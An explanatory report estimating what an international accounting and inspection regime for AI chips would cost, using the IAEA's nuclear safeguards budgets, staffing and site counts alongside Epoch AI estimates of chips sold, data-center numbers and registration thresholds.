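# What it would cost to account for AI chips, compared with IAEA nuclear safeguards

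## What do nuclear safeguards and compute accountancy count?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization that promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Safeguards are the technical measures it uses to do this checking. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other checks at over 1,300 sites, with a few hundred inspectors and a budget under 200 million euros. Compute accountancy would apply the same idea to AI chips, the specialized processors that companies use to train and run AI models. An official body would record how many chips exist, where they are and who holds them, and would send inspectors to check the records.

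No international body keeps a common ledger of AI chips or has the right to enter data centers around the world and count the chips, though governments restrict some exports and companies keep their own inventories. Any figure for the cost of such a system is therefore an estimate. The IAEA is a reasonable starting point for that estimate because it has kept a common ledger of nuclear material since the 1960s.

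### Keeping the books on nuclear material

Most of the IAEA's authority to inspect comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check compliance. These agreements follow an IAEA template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A state that signs one accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities.

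Each state must set up a national system to account for its nuclear material and divide its nuclear sites into material balance areas, zones drawn so that all material crossing their boundaries can be measured. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect, the state sends the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material. After that, it reports each month's receipts, shipments and losses within 30 days of the month's end. Facility operators periodically take a physical inventory by measuring all the material on hand, and the state reports the resulting balance with a list of every batch. Before a new facility receives any material, the state describes it to the IAEA, including its layout and the route material takes through it. Accounting starts when the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so it does not cover mines and ore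 mills.

IAEA inspectors then compare the state's reports with the operator's records, and the records with what is in the building. They count items, make their own measurements and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also put tamper-indicating seals on containers and install cameras, so they may not have to remeasure everything at the next visit. In 2025 the agency kept nearly 1,400 cameras in place and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

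Most IAEA inspections are routine, either scheduled or at short notice. According to the agency's overview of safeguards, inspectors may also visit to check an initial report, to confirm that a building matches its declared design, or to make a special inspection when a state's explanations are not enough. The agency calls any of these visits an in-field verification.

At the end of each accounting period comes a subtraction:

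material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

The bracket gives the book inventory, the amount that should be there, and the closing inventory is the amount that people found. In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the difference is almost never exactly zero, because every scale and every sample has some error. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms puts the expected uncertainty at 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. If a plant separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year, the uncertainty would be about 80 kilograms. That is ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. Where the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and someone has to investigate any other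 result. The cause is often a bookkeeping mistake.

Accounts that balance show only that the declared material is present. In the 1990s, after the IAEA had discovered undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive agreements, its board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, usually on 24 hours' notice. Establishing that a state has nothing undeclared is much harder to finish. Of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in 2024, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it concluded only that the declared material had, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

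The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, as the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, notes. They have volunteered a selection of civilian facilities. The IAEA's costs therefore do not include full accounting in the United States or China, where a compute inspectorate would have the most chips to count.

### Counting chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple calculations in parallel. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Technicians mount several chips in a server, often eight, stack the servers in racks and connect the racks with fast cables. An AI data center is the building that houses this equipment, along with its power supply and cooling. Chips number in the millions and differ widely in speed, so analysts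 often convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip with twice an H100's computing power counts as two. An inspector in a data center, however, counts physical items with serial numbers, and that count can differ greatly from the number of H100-equivalents.

Proposals for a chip ledger borrow from the nuclear one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed starting with a unique identifier for every state-of-the-art chip and a registry of those identifiers, then adding chain-of-custody rules and random audits, and later monitoring features on the chips themselves. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. One counterpart, the "Hardware Inventory Report", adapts the itemized list that states attach to their nuclear balances.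 A company would declare a data center's chips, servers, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. The declaration would be confidential, as states' declarations to the IAEA are. Krawec rates the idea as sound but its feasibility as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports.

The subtraction works for chips as it does for fuel assemblies. Suppose a data center opens the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships out 500. Its books should show 11,500. If a full count finds 11,480, then 20 chips are missing and the operator has to explain why. Nobody has to weigh or sample a chip, so measurement error can't account for the gap, and in this respect chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution. An inspector with a scanner could also pick serial numbers at random from the list and look for those chips. The subtraction can't detect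 a chip that was never entered in the ledger.

MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verifying AI agreements recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because many data centers don't train AI and the supply chain for advanced chips has narrow bottlenecks. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI.) A registry that began at the factory would record new chips as they were made. Owners of chips sold earlier would have to declare them in something like the IAEA's initial report, and an inspectorate would have to rely on sales records, where it could get them, to judge whether the declarations were complete.

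### Where a chip is, and what it is doing

Inspectors can mostly tell how nuclear material is being used by checking where it is. Plutonium that they find in its declared store is not inside a weapon. An operator could also alter a facility to produce material in secret, which is one reason inspectors verify facility designs, but the usual worry is that material has left the place where it belongs.

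An operator can use a chip to answer customers' questions one day and for a forbidden training run the next, without moving it. MIRI therefore treats tracking chips and verifying their use as separate goals with separate methods. To track chips, inspectors could count them in person, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI thinks inspectors could start doing this almost immediately with current technology. To verify use, operators might log what their chips compute so that auditors could later examine the logs and re-run a fraction of the work on hardware that both sides trust. Inspectors might also try to recognize large training runs from outside by their power draw and network traffic.

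These methods are less ready. Logs and re-runs may expose the code, model weights and training data that companies guard most closely. Power and traffic readings reveal less, but a cheating operator can try to disguise them, and MIRI concedes that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against an adversary.

Checking how chips are used should also cost much more than counting them. To count chips, inspectors read serial numbers during a visit and may not return for a year. Checking use has to cover the months between visits, which requires equipment that stays on site or in the chips and staff who can tell one kind of computation from another. It may also require a trusted computing cluster on which to repeat the computations. The IAEA's experience is a fair guide to the cost of counting but much less help with the cost of checking use, so an estimate for "verifying AI chips" means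 little unless the reader knows which job it includes. Counting is still useful by itself because it can reveal that chips have gone to a buyer who should not have them. It is also necessary for checking use, since inspectors cannot monitor chips they do not know about.

### Sites, items, inspector-days and money

Nuclear safeguards and a future system for chips can be compared by their sites, their items and the amount of missing material that would matter. Sites are the places inspectors have to reach. For the IAEA, these are nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities", such as laboratories that hold small amounts of material. For compute, they would be data centers and chip storage sites. Items are the things inspectors check at each site, such as fuel assemblies, drums of powder or accelerators. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to define how much missing material would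 matter. Chips have no such agreed figure, and the parties to an agreement would have to choose one, because inspectors need many more checks to be sure of noticing 100 missing chips than 10,000.

Safeguards agreements measure inspection labor in inspector-days. An inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, and under the IAEA's definition even a short visit counts as a full day. The unit excludes travel and rest days, although the agency has a separate measure of time in the field that includes them. Dividing a workload in inspector-days by the working days in a year therefore underestimates the number of inspectors needed.

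Cost is the easiest quantity to misread, because the inspectorate's budget covers only part of it. Under the IAEA's template agreement, each side pays for its own duties. The agency pays for its inspectors and any extra measurements they request, and it reimburses a member state's extraordinary expenses only if it agreed to them in advance. The IAEA's accounts exclude the cost of the national accounting office and of the plant employees who prepare the inventory and escort inspectors. Under the same terms, governments and data-center companies would pay much of the cost of a chip regime.

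Calls for an "IAEA for AI" multiplied in mid-2023. By Belfield's account, they came from academics, companies, states, the Pope and the UN secretary-general, and critics replied that governments did not agree on the danger and that software is too intangible to inspect like uranium. Supporters also differ on how much such a body could monitor. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, likes the idea and thinks chip supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But Brundage wrote in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that tracking the ten largest data centers may be very feasible, while tracking the top 100 will be much harder, let alone the top 1,000.

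## What does the IAEA spend on safeguards, and how many people does it take?

The IAEA accounts for nuclear material at nearly 1,400 sites. Its member states approved 171.4 million euros for safeguards in 2026, and voluntary donations add to that. In 2023 the agency had 848 safeguards staff, most of whom were not inspectors. For comparison, Brundage expects monitoring data centers to become much harder somewhere between ten and a thousand of them.

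### The 2026 budget

All member states pay assessed shares of the IAEA's regular budget, and some also make voluntary contributions, which the agency calls extrabudgetary funds. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for running costs at 436.1 million euros. The Nuclear Verification programme, which is almost entirely safeguards, gets 171.4 million of that, or 39 percent. The rest goes to five other programmes, which cover nuclear power, nuclear techniques in fields such as medicine and farming, safety and security, administration, and technical cooperation with developing countries.

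Nuclear Verification also had 171.4 million euros in 2025. The agency's staff had proposed a rise of 3.8 percent a year to cover higher prices, which would have added about 6.5 million euros in 2026. Member states chose zero nominal growth instead, which kept the budget at the same number of euros. In May 2026 the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, pointed out that the draft budget for 2027 left out the adjustment again. At the agency's rate of 3.8 percent a year, 171.4 million euros will be worth about 7 percent less in 2027 than in 2025. Some of the money also comes late, because the United States and China, which together owe 45 percent of the agency's budget, have increasingly missed payment dates, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*.

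Donors pay for part of what the regular budget does not cover. For 2026 the IAEA listed further safeguards activities that would cost 40.2 million euros to run, plus 11.1 million in capital spending such as new equipment. It calls these "unfunded" because it still has to find donors for them. Together with the regular budget, including its 1 million euros for capital spending, they would bring the cost of the 2026 programme to 223.7 million euros. Actual spending will probably be lower. The agency had 28 million euros of extrabudgetary safeguards money in 2023, and the same amount in 2026 would bring the total to about 200 million.

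The IAEA looks to donors to fund some basic parts of its safeguards work. It plans to spend 33.7 million euros on safeguards instruments in 2026, but its regular budget covers only three-quarters of that. It also looks to donors for much of the cost of training national officials and maintaining its computer systems. The regular budget is therefore less than the full cost of safeguards.

### Where the money goes

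The IAEA divides its 2026 verification budget as follows, in millions of euros. The right-hand column shows the running costs it needs donors to cover.

| Activity | Regular budget | Unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and evaluating states (three operations divisions) | 68.6 | 1.4 |
| Instruments | 25.0 | 8.7 |
| Computer systems and information security | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 1.6 |
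| Information analysis | 14.4 | 5.2 |
| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Planning, methods and training | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Iran nuclear deal and North Korea | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Special projects | 1.9 | 0 |
| Total | 171.4 | 40.2 |

Much of the cost of safeguards arises far from any nuclear site. The three operations divisions, which carry out inspections and are each responsible for a group of states, get 40 percent of the regular safeguards budget. Instruments, computer systems, information analysis and laboratories together get 41 percent. Technicians prepare and repair the equipment that inspectors take with them or leave in place. Analysts check each state's declarations, work out whether its material balances are plausible, and study satellite images and open sources.

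Some of these costs would carry over to chips better than others. A chip inspectorate would need analysts to look for undeclared purchases and secure computer systems for its registry, but it would have little use for a chemistry laboratory. In 2024 the IAEA collected about 1,300 samples of nuclear material and of dust and other traces from the environment. If it collects as many in 2026, that year's laboratory budget comes to nearly 10,000 euros a sample.

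The IAEA as a whole spends 74 percent of its regular running budget on salaries and benefits and only 4 percent on travel. It does not give this split for safeguards alone, where the share for travel may be higher. Even so, cheaper flights or shorter trips would save little unless they also allowed the agency to employ fewer people.

The 171.4 million euros also leaves out most of the agency's central administration. The IAEA charges Nuclear Verification 13.5 million for shared services, but a separate programme of 94.6 million pays for top management, lawyers, and the finance and personnel offices. Nuclear Verification accounts for half of the combined budget of the five programmes that rely on those offices. Adding half of the 94.6 million, about 47 million euros, would raise the regular cost of safeguards to about 219 million. This allocation is crude, because an inspection programme may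 need more or less legal and financial help than a medical one. But a new chip inspectorate would have to pay for all of its own administration unless it were housed in an existing body and could share that body's.

### Inspectors and other staff

The IAEA's core group of inspectors makes up about a third of its safeguards staff. The agency had 848 safeguards staff in 2023, and an undated IAEA brochure, whose figures for states and field days fit that year, lists over 275 inspectors in the core group.

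The agency recorded 14,302 days in the field in 2023, including travel and rest days, or about 50 days for each of 275 inspectors. The average for inspectors may be lower if some of those days belong to colleagues who install or service equipment. Inspectors spend most of the rest of the year preparing inspections, writing up the results and evaluating states. Each year, the agency draws up an implementation plan for each state and evaluates everything it knows about the state's nuclear activities.

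A planner who assumed that each chip inspector could spend 200 days a year in data centers would hire only a quarter of the inspectors that the IAEA's practice implies. Counting chips might leave less to write up than measuring plutonium does, so chip inspectors could perhaps travel more, but a planner who assumed this would have to explain who did the evaluation.

The agency takes on few new inspectors at a time. Its introductory course in 2024 had 11, equal to about 4 percent of the core group. The agency offered safeguards courses to its staff 119 times that year. A new inspectorate would have to train its entire first group at once.

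### What one site costs

For 2023, the IAEA set out its staff, money, sites and field time side by side. It covered 1,367 sites, carried out 3,136 in-field verifications and spent 14,302 days in the field. Its safeguards money came to 162 million euros of regular budget plus the 28 million from donors. The unit costs follow by division:

- Total: 162 million + 28 million = 190 million euros
- Cost per site: 190 million ÷ 1,367 = about 139,000 euros
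- Cost per in-field verification: 190 million ÷ 3,136 = about 61,000 euros
- Field time per site: 14,302 ÷ 1,367 = about 10.5 days
- Field time per in-field verification: 14,302 ÷ 3,136 = about 4.6 days

So the average site had a little over two visits in the year, and each visit took an average of 4.6 person-days, equivalent to two inspectors being away for just over two days.

The figure of 61,000 euros per visit includes a share of the headquarters analysts, laboratories, computer systems and equipment, so canceling one visit would save less than that. The operations divisions alone account for 68.6 million euros in 2026. Divided by the roughly 1,380 sites and 3,150 verifications that the IAEA reported for 2024, that is about 50,000 euros per site and 22,000 per verification. With a share of central administration included, the regular budget alone comes to nearly 160,000 euros per site.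 An estimate for data centers that borrows an IAEA unit cost can therefore be off by a factor of three, even before accounting for the differences between data centers and reactors.

The site count also includes very different places. A university laboratory with a few grams of uranium, which the IAEA classes as a "location outside facilities", counts as one site, and so does an enrichment plant that handles tonnes. In 2024 the agency had cameras at only 231 of its sites. The 139,000-euro average would be a poor guide to the cost of monitoring either a very large data center or a server room with a few dozen chips.

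Safeguards look cheap relative to the amount of material they cover. In 2023 the agency had 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards, each an amount that could make a bomb, and it spent about 800 euros per significant quantity. Much of that material is plutonium inside spent reactor fuel, which inspectors can seal or watch by camera rather than measure again at every visit.

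### From 2018 to 2025

The agency's funding has grown faster than its field activity. The table compares 2018 with 2023, and its last two rows divide combined regular and extrabudgetary funding by the number of sites and the number of verifications. The 2018 figures come from the American Nuclear Society, a professional association.

| | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1,314 | 1,367 | +4% |
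| In-field verifications | 3,011 | 3,136 | +4% |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 | +5% |
| Nuclear and environmental samples | 968 | 1,165 | +20% |
| Safeguards staff | 918 (with contractors) | 848 | −8% |
| Regular budget (million euros) | 138.6 | 162 | +17% |
| Extrabudgetary funds (million euros) | 18.9 | 28 | +48% |
| Cost per site (euros) | 120,000 | 139,000 | +16% |
| Cost per in-field verification (euros) | 52,000 | 61,000 | +16% |

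Total funding rose by 21 percent, but consumer prices in the euro area rose by nearly a fifth over the same years, so the agency had hardly any more to spend in real terms. Donors supplied more than a quarter of the increase. The fall in staff is harder to interpret, because the 2018 figure includes contractors and the 2023 figure may not. If the agency had more than 70 contractors in 2018, its staff excluding contractors may have grown. There is no sign of the large expansion that a growing workload might have called for. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wrote in the foreword to the 2026–2027 budget that the agency was applying safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material and facilities.

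The IAEA has carried out close to 3,000 in-field verifications a year for most of this period. The total rose from 2,843 in 2017 to 3,011 in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. It passed 3,150 in 2024. In 2025 it fell back to nearly 3,000, in 191 states, Xinhua reported from the agency's safeguards symposium. By July 2026 the number of states had reached 192, according to Madden (2026), a safeguards evaluator at the IAEA, in *Viewpoint*. Field time reached more than 14,500 days in 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but that included visits postponed during the pandemic. The agency also bought many more commercial satellite images, 1,768 in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025.

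The agency copes partly by planning safeguards for each state as a whole instead of applying the same checklist at every facility. Where it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can visit less often, because an undeclared plant to process diverted material is less likely. It wrote or updated such plans for 15 states in 2024. The European Union told the agency's board that it supports the method as a way to make safeguards more efficient (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

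A chip inspectorate could not count on this saving in its first years. The IAEA reduces its visits to a state only after evaluating the state's whole nuclear program, and it has not finished that evaluation for dozens of states. Flat budgets also reflect what member states were willing to pay, which may be less than the work requires. If governments held a chip inspectorate's budget flat while the number of chips grew, the inspectorate would have to check a smaller share of them.

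### The most demanding states

Effort per state varies even more than effort per site. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 182 states with comprehensive agreements. Of these, 99 had a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual procedures because the state has little or no nuclear material. Those 99 states account for very few inspections.

Iran is the most expensive state in the IAEA's 2026 budget. The agency set aside 10.5 million euros from its regular budget for ordinary safeguards there, which have a dedicated office. It budgeted 46.4 million euros for inspecting and evaluating the states that have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. There were 137 of these states in 2024, so the average was about 340,000 euros per state, and Iran's allotment was about thirty times that. The average covers countries with dozens of reactors as well as countries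 with none, but the comparison shows how much one difficult case can cost.

The 2015 nuclear deal adds to the cost of safeguards in Iran. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA agreed to check that Iran kept to them. For 2026 the agency budgeted 2.3 million euros for this work from its regular budget and hoped to raise another 4.6 million from donors. If it raised the full amount, its work in Iran, including ordinary safeguards, would cost 17.4 million euros. This total covers only direct costs and excludes Iran's share of the laboratories, instruments and computer systems.

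The agency could not carry out the work as planned. Iran had stopped implementing its commitments under the deal years earlier. The European Union noted that in 2025 the IAEA could not reach any conclusion about material Iran had previously declared at several facilities. In February 2026 inspectors stopped all in-field verification in Iran, according to a statement by the agency's director general published in June (IAEA, 2026). This may save the agency some travel costs, but it still has to evaluate Iran and be ready to return.

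The IAEA still spends money on North Korea, though it made no visits there in 2024 and had no access to the main nuclear site at Yongbyon. Its 2026 budget contains 0.9 million euros for North Korea, with another 0.35 million to come from donors. The money pays for monitoring the nuclear program from outside the country and keeping inspection plans and trained staff ready. A chip inspectorate would have the same kind of expense if a country with many AI chips refused inspectors.

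A single complex plant can also be costly before it opens. Japan is building J-MOX, a factory that will make reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides. The agency budgeted 789,000 euros for each of 2026 and 2027 to design its safeguards there, excluding major capital investment. The two-year total is more than eleven times the annual cost of an average site. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, built to separate plutonium from spent fuel, has no budget line of its own, so the cost of inspecting it is part of the general lines for states with both agreements.

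Such plants are expensive to safeguard because they handle plutonium as powder or liquid, which is hard to measure exactly, so the agency also needs cameras, sensors and frequent inspections. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a very large cluster where inspectors had to check what the chips were computing as well as count them.

India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT and have older agreements that cover only particular facilities and materials. The IAEA budgeted 3.5 million euros for the three states in 2026, an average of nearly 1.2 million each. That is more than three times the average for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol.

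The IAEA gives the five nuclear-weapon states the least attention relative to the size of their nuclear industries. Its regular budget for 2026 provides 1.5 million euros for safeguards at selected civilian facilities that the five have offered for inspection, less than 1 percent of the Nuclear Verification total. Iran's ordinary safeguards receive nearly seven times as much from the regular budget as all five states together. One of the three operations divisions has no regular money for its work in the nuclear-weapon states and depends on donors for the 845,000 euros it would need.

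## How many AI chips and data centers would have to be accounted for?

The IAEA knows how many sites it covers because governments declare them. Nobody has to declare AI chips to an international body, so researchers estimate their number from company accounts, power use and satellite images. Their figures imply that customers had bought roughly 30 million AI chips by the end of 2026, with the combined computing power of nearly 50 million Nvidia H100s. The number of sites could be fewer than a hundred or more than ten thousand, depending on the smallest cluster that the rules cover.

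### Chips sold and chips in use

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that maintains databases of AI hardware. The group's *AI Chip Sales* converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, is about 0.26.

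Chip companies seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI uses a different method for each. It divides revenue from AI chips by estimated prices for Nvidia and AMD. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google paid Broadcom and divides that by an estimated price per chip. It relies mainly on a company statement for Amazon and on outside analysts for Huawei. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this database puts sales at more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and about 20 million in total by the end of that year.

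About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if buyers take three months to install chips, or about 12 million if they take six, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An inspectorate would also have to account for chips not yet installed, in warehouses and server factories.

The stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents. At that growth rate, sales in 2026 would be about 29 million, bringing the total ever sold to about 49 million. Between 31 and 39 million of these would be running at the end of 2026, depending on how long installation takes.

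Epoch AI's list of large data centers gives a similar result. The 99 sites on it had 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computer equipment in late November 2026, and the five largest had about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, all 99 would hold about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, which implies a world total of about 37 million. That is probably a little high, because older sites have less computing power per megawatt. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, since Epoch AI derived the 46 percent from its own sales figures. Its 90 percent range for coverage, 30 to 79 percent, implies a world total of 22 to 57 million. The calculations below use 35 million.

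### How many physical chips

No one publishes a world total of the chips with serial numbers that inspectors would count. The table gives a rough count up to the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's company figures. The ranges for Google and AMD come from dividing estimated spending by plausible average prices.

| Chips | Millions | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell, outside China | 7.0 | To October 2025 | Company statement |
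| Nvidia H20, made for China | 1.4 | 2024 to spring 2025 | Analysts and reported revenue |
| Google TPU | 3.3–4.9 | 2024–2025 | About $19.5 billion at $4,000–6,000 each |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 | To early 2026 | Company statement |
| Older Amazon chips | 0.2–1.0 | 2024 | Analysts |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.25 | 2024–2025 | Analysts |
| AMD Instinct | 0.5–0.9 | 2024 to September 2025 | About $9–10 billion at $11,000–18,000 each |
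| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.14 | 2024–2025 | Annual report |
| Total | 15–18 | | |

The total leaves out Nvidia's older A100s, its sales in the last two months of 2025, and the "hundreds of thousands" of chips that Meta says it has made for itself. With these included, there were probably between 17 and 21 million chips. That is close to the number of H100-equivalents only because millions of chips weaker than an H100 offset millions of stronger ones.

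The total computing power of AI chips shipped is now growing faster than the number of chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose 75 percent in the year to January 2026, and its newest chips cost more apiece than the old ones, so the number of chips it sold probably grew by less than 75 percent. But the computing power it shipped nearly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership.

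If the average chip sold in 2026 had 2 to 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, the 29 million H100-equivalents sold that year were 12 to 15 million physical chips. That would bring the number ever sold to about 29 to 36 million. Sales of weaker chips, such as Huawei's, would raise that total.

### How far off the estimates could be

Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges span about a factor of two. Even informed outsiders can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, largely from evidence about Amazon's data centers, that the company had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million.

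The Nvidia estimates were more accurate. Through October 2025, Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 2.5 million chips of the later Blackwell generation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the figures at 4 million and 3 million.

Epoch AI's count leaves out several smaller makers, including Intel and Cerebras, which it thinks account for less than 10 percent of world AI compute. It also includes chips that owners have scrapped. This makes little difference to the total, because most chips are new, but a ledger would need proof that each retired chip had been destroyed. Otherwise an owner could easily explain a missing chip by claiming to have scrapped it.

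Requiring chipmakers to hand over their sales records would remove much of this uncertainty. Nvidia knows how many chips it shipped and to which direct customers, but it knows less about where the chips are now, because many of those customers build servers and resell them.

### Counting data centers

The world has tens of thousands of data centers, counting company server rooms, and no one has a complete list. The *New York Times*, in a passage reprinted by the chip newsletter *Weekly*, said the industry's lack of transparency makes it difficult to measure even the total number. That total matters little for compute accountancy, because most of these data centers have few or no AI chips.

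The number of data centers that have AI chips is also unknown. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* database, which the group no longer updates, contains more than 500 clusters and covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity in March 2025. If the rest of the world's compute was in clusters of similar size, the world had about 2,500 to 5,000 clusters. This is only a rough guide to the number of sites, because the database includes planned clusters and one site can hold several.

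Researchers know the largest sites much better. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator. Its analysts find candidate sites in news reports, local permits and satellite images, where they look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate each site's computing power from the size and number of its cooling units.

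Estimating a data center's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment works well on big sites. At Google's data center in Omaha, the cooling model almost exactly matched a figure in a permit document. By Epoch AI's own analysis, its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity 80 percent of the time. But the analysts first got 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, and one of them can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Satellite images can show that a large site exists and roughly how big it is, but not whether someone has removed 5,000 chips from it.

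Public coverage is also much better in the United States than elsewhere. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many data centers below 100 megawatts, which is enough power for about 110,000 H100-equivalents with the newest chips.

### Who holds the chips, and where

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. A chip registry could therefore cover most of the world's AI compute with declarations from these five companies, which already keep detailed inventories.

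The companies that use the chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI in December 2025, more than for any other AI developer. OpenAI rented nearly all of them. The owner or operator could declare the chips, but a regime that also checked what the chips were computing would have to deal with the tenant.

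The other 29 percent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, is harder to trace. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million, according to *Weekly*, and xAI had about 550,000 at its two Memphis data centers. That leaves about 4 million with smaller cloud companies and other buyers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has no full breakdown of them. Its figures for China also exclude smuggled chips. Governments would learn the most from a registry about these holdings, and declarations for them would probably be late or missing most often.

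About three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance was located in the United States and 15 percent in China, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Chinese companies had 6 percent of AI chips at the end of 2025, but the two figures count different things, and the supercomputer database covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. Either way, a chip inspectorate would do most of its counting in the United States.

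China's share of new chips may shrink. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

The chips are also concentrated in a small number of places. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The next four are OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. Together, the five sites hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent of an assumed world total of 35 million. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list.

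### Where to set the threshold

An agreement would need to set a minimum size for clusters that must be declared. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed 25 working sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Together they had about 6.8 million, or roughly 30 percent of the compute then running. By November the whole list, which includes smaller sites, had grown to 99 sites and 46 percent of running compute. Some large sites, especially in China, are probably missing. A fair guess is that the world has 50 to 100 sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents.

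The next table extends the estimate to smaller clusters. Only its first row uses data about individual sites. The other rows assume that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 hold 35 percent of world compute and average 30,000, that clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 hold 15 percent and average 3,000, and that clusters of 16 to 1,000 hold 4 percent and average 100.

| Smallest cluster covered (H100-equivalents) | Sites | Share of world AI compute |
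|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 75 | 45% |
| 10,000 | about 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | about 2,200 | 95% |
| 16 | about 16,000 | 99% |

The shares could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, but the second row has an upper limit. About 19 million H100-equivalents are outside Epoch AI's list, so at most 1,900 unlisted sites could have 10,000 or more. The last row has no useful limit. Every 1 percent of world compute in clusters averaging 100 H100-equivalents adds 3,500 places, so the row would rise to about 37,000 if small clusters held 10 percent of the total instead of 4.

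Covering the last few percent of the chips therefore requires many more sites. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 1,000 adds 15 percent of the world's compute and about 1,700 sites. Lowering it further to 16 adds another 4 percent of compute and 14,000 sites.

A fixed threshold also covers more sites each year. In September 2024, Colossus 1 was the only site known to have reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. Less than two years later there were 25. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months, which means much of the growth is at sites that inspectors would already be visiting. Still, to keep the list short, governments would have to raise the threshold regularly and accept larger unregistered clusters each time.

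### MIRI's plan to consolidate the chips

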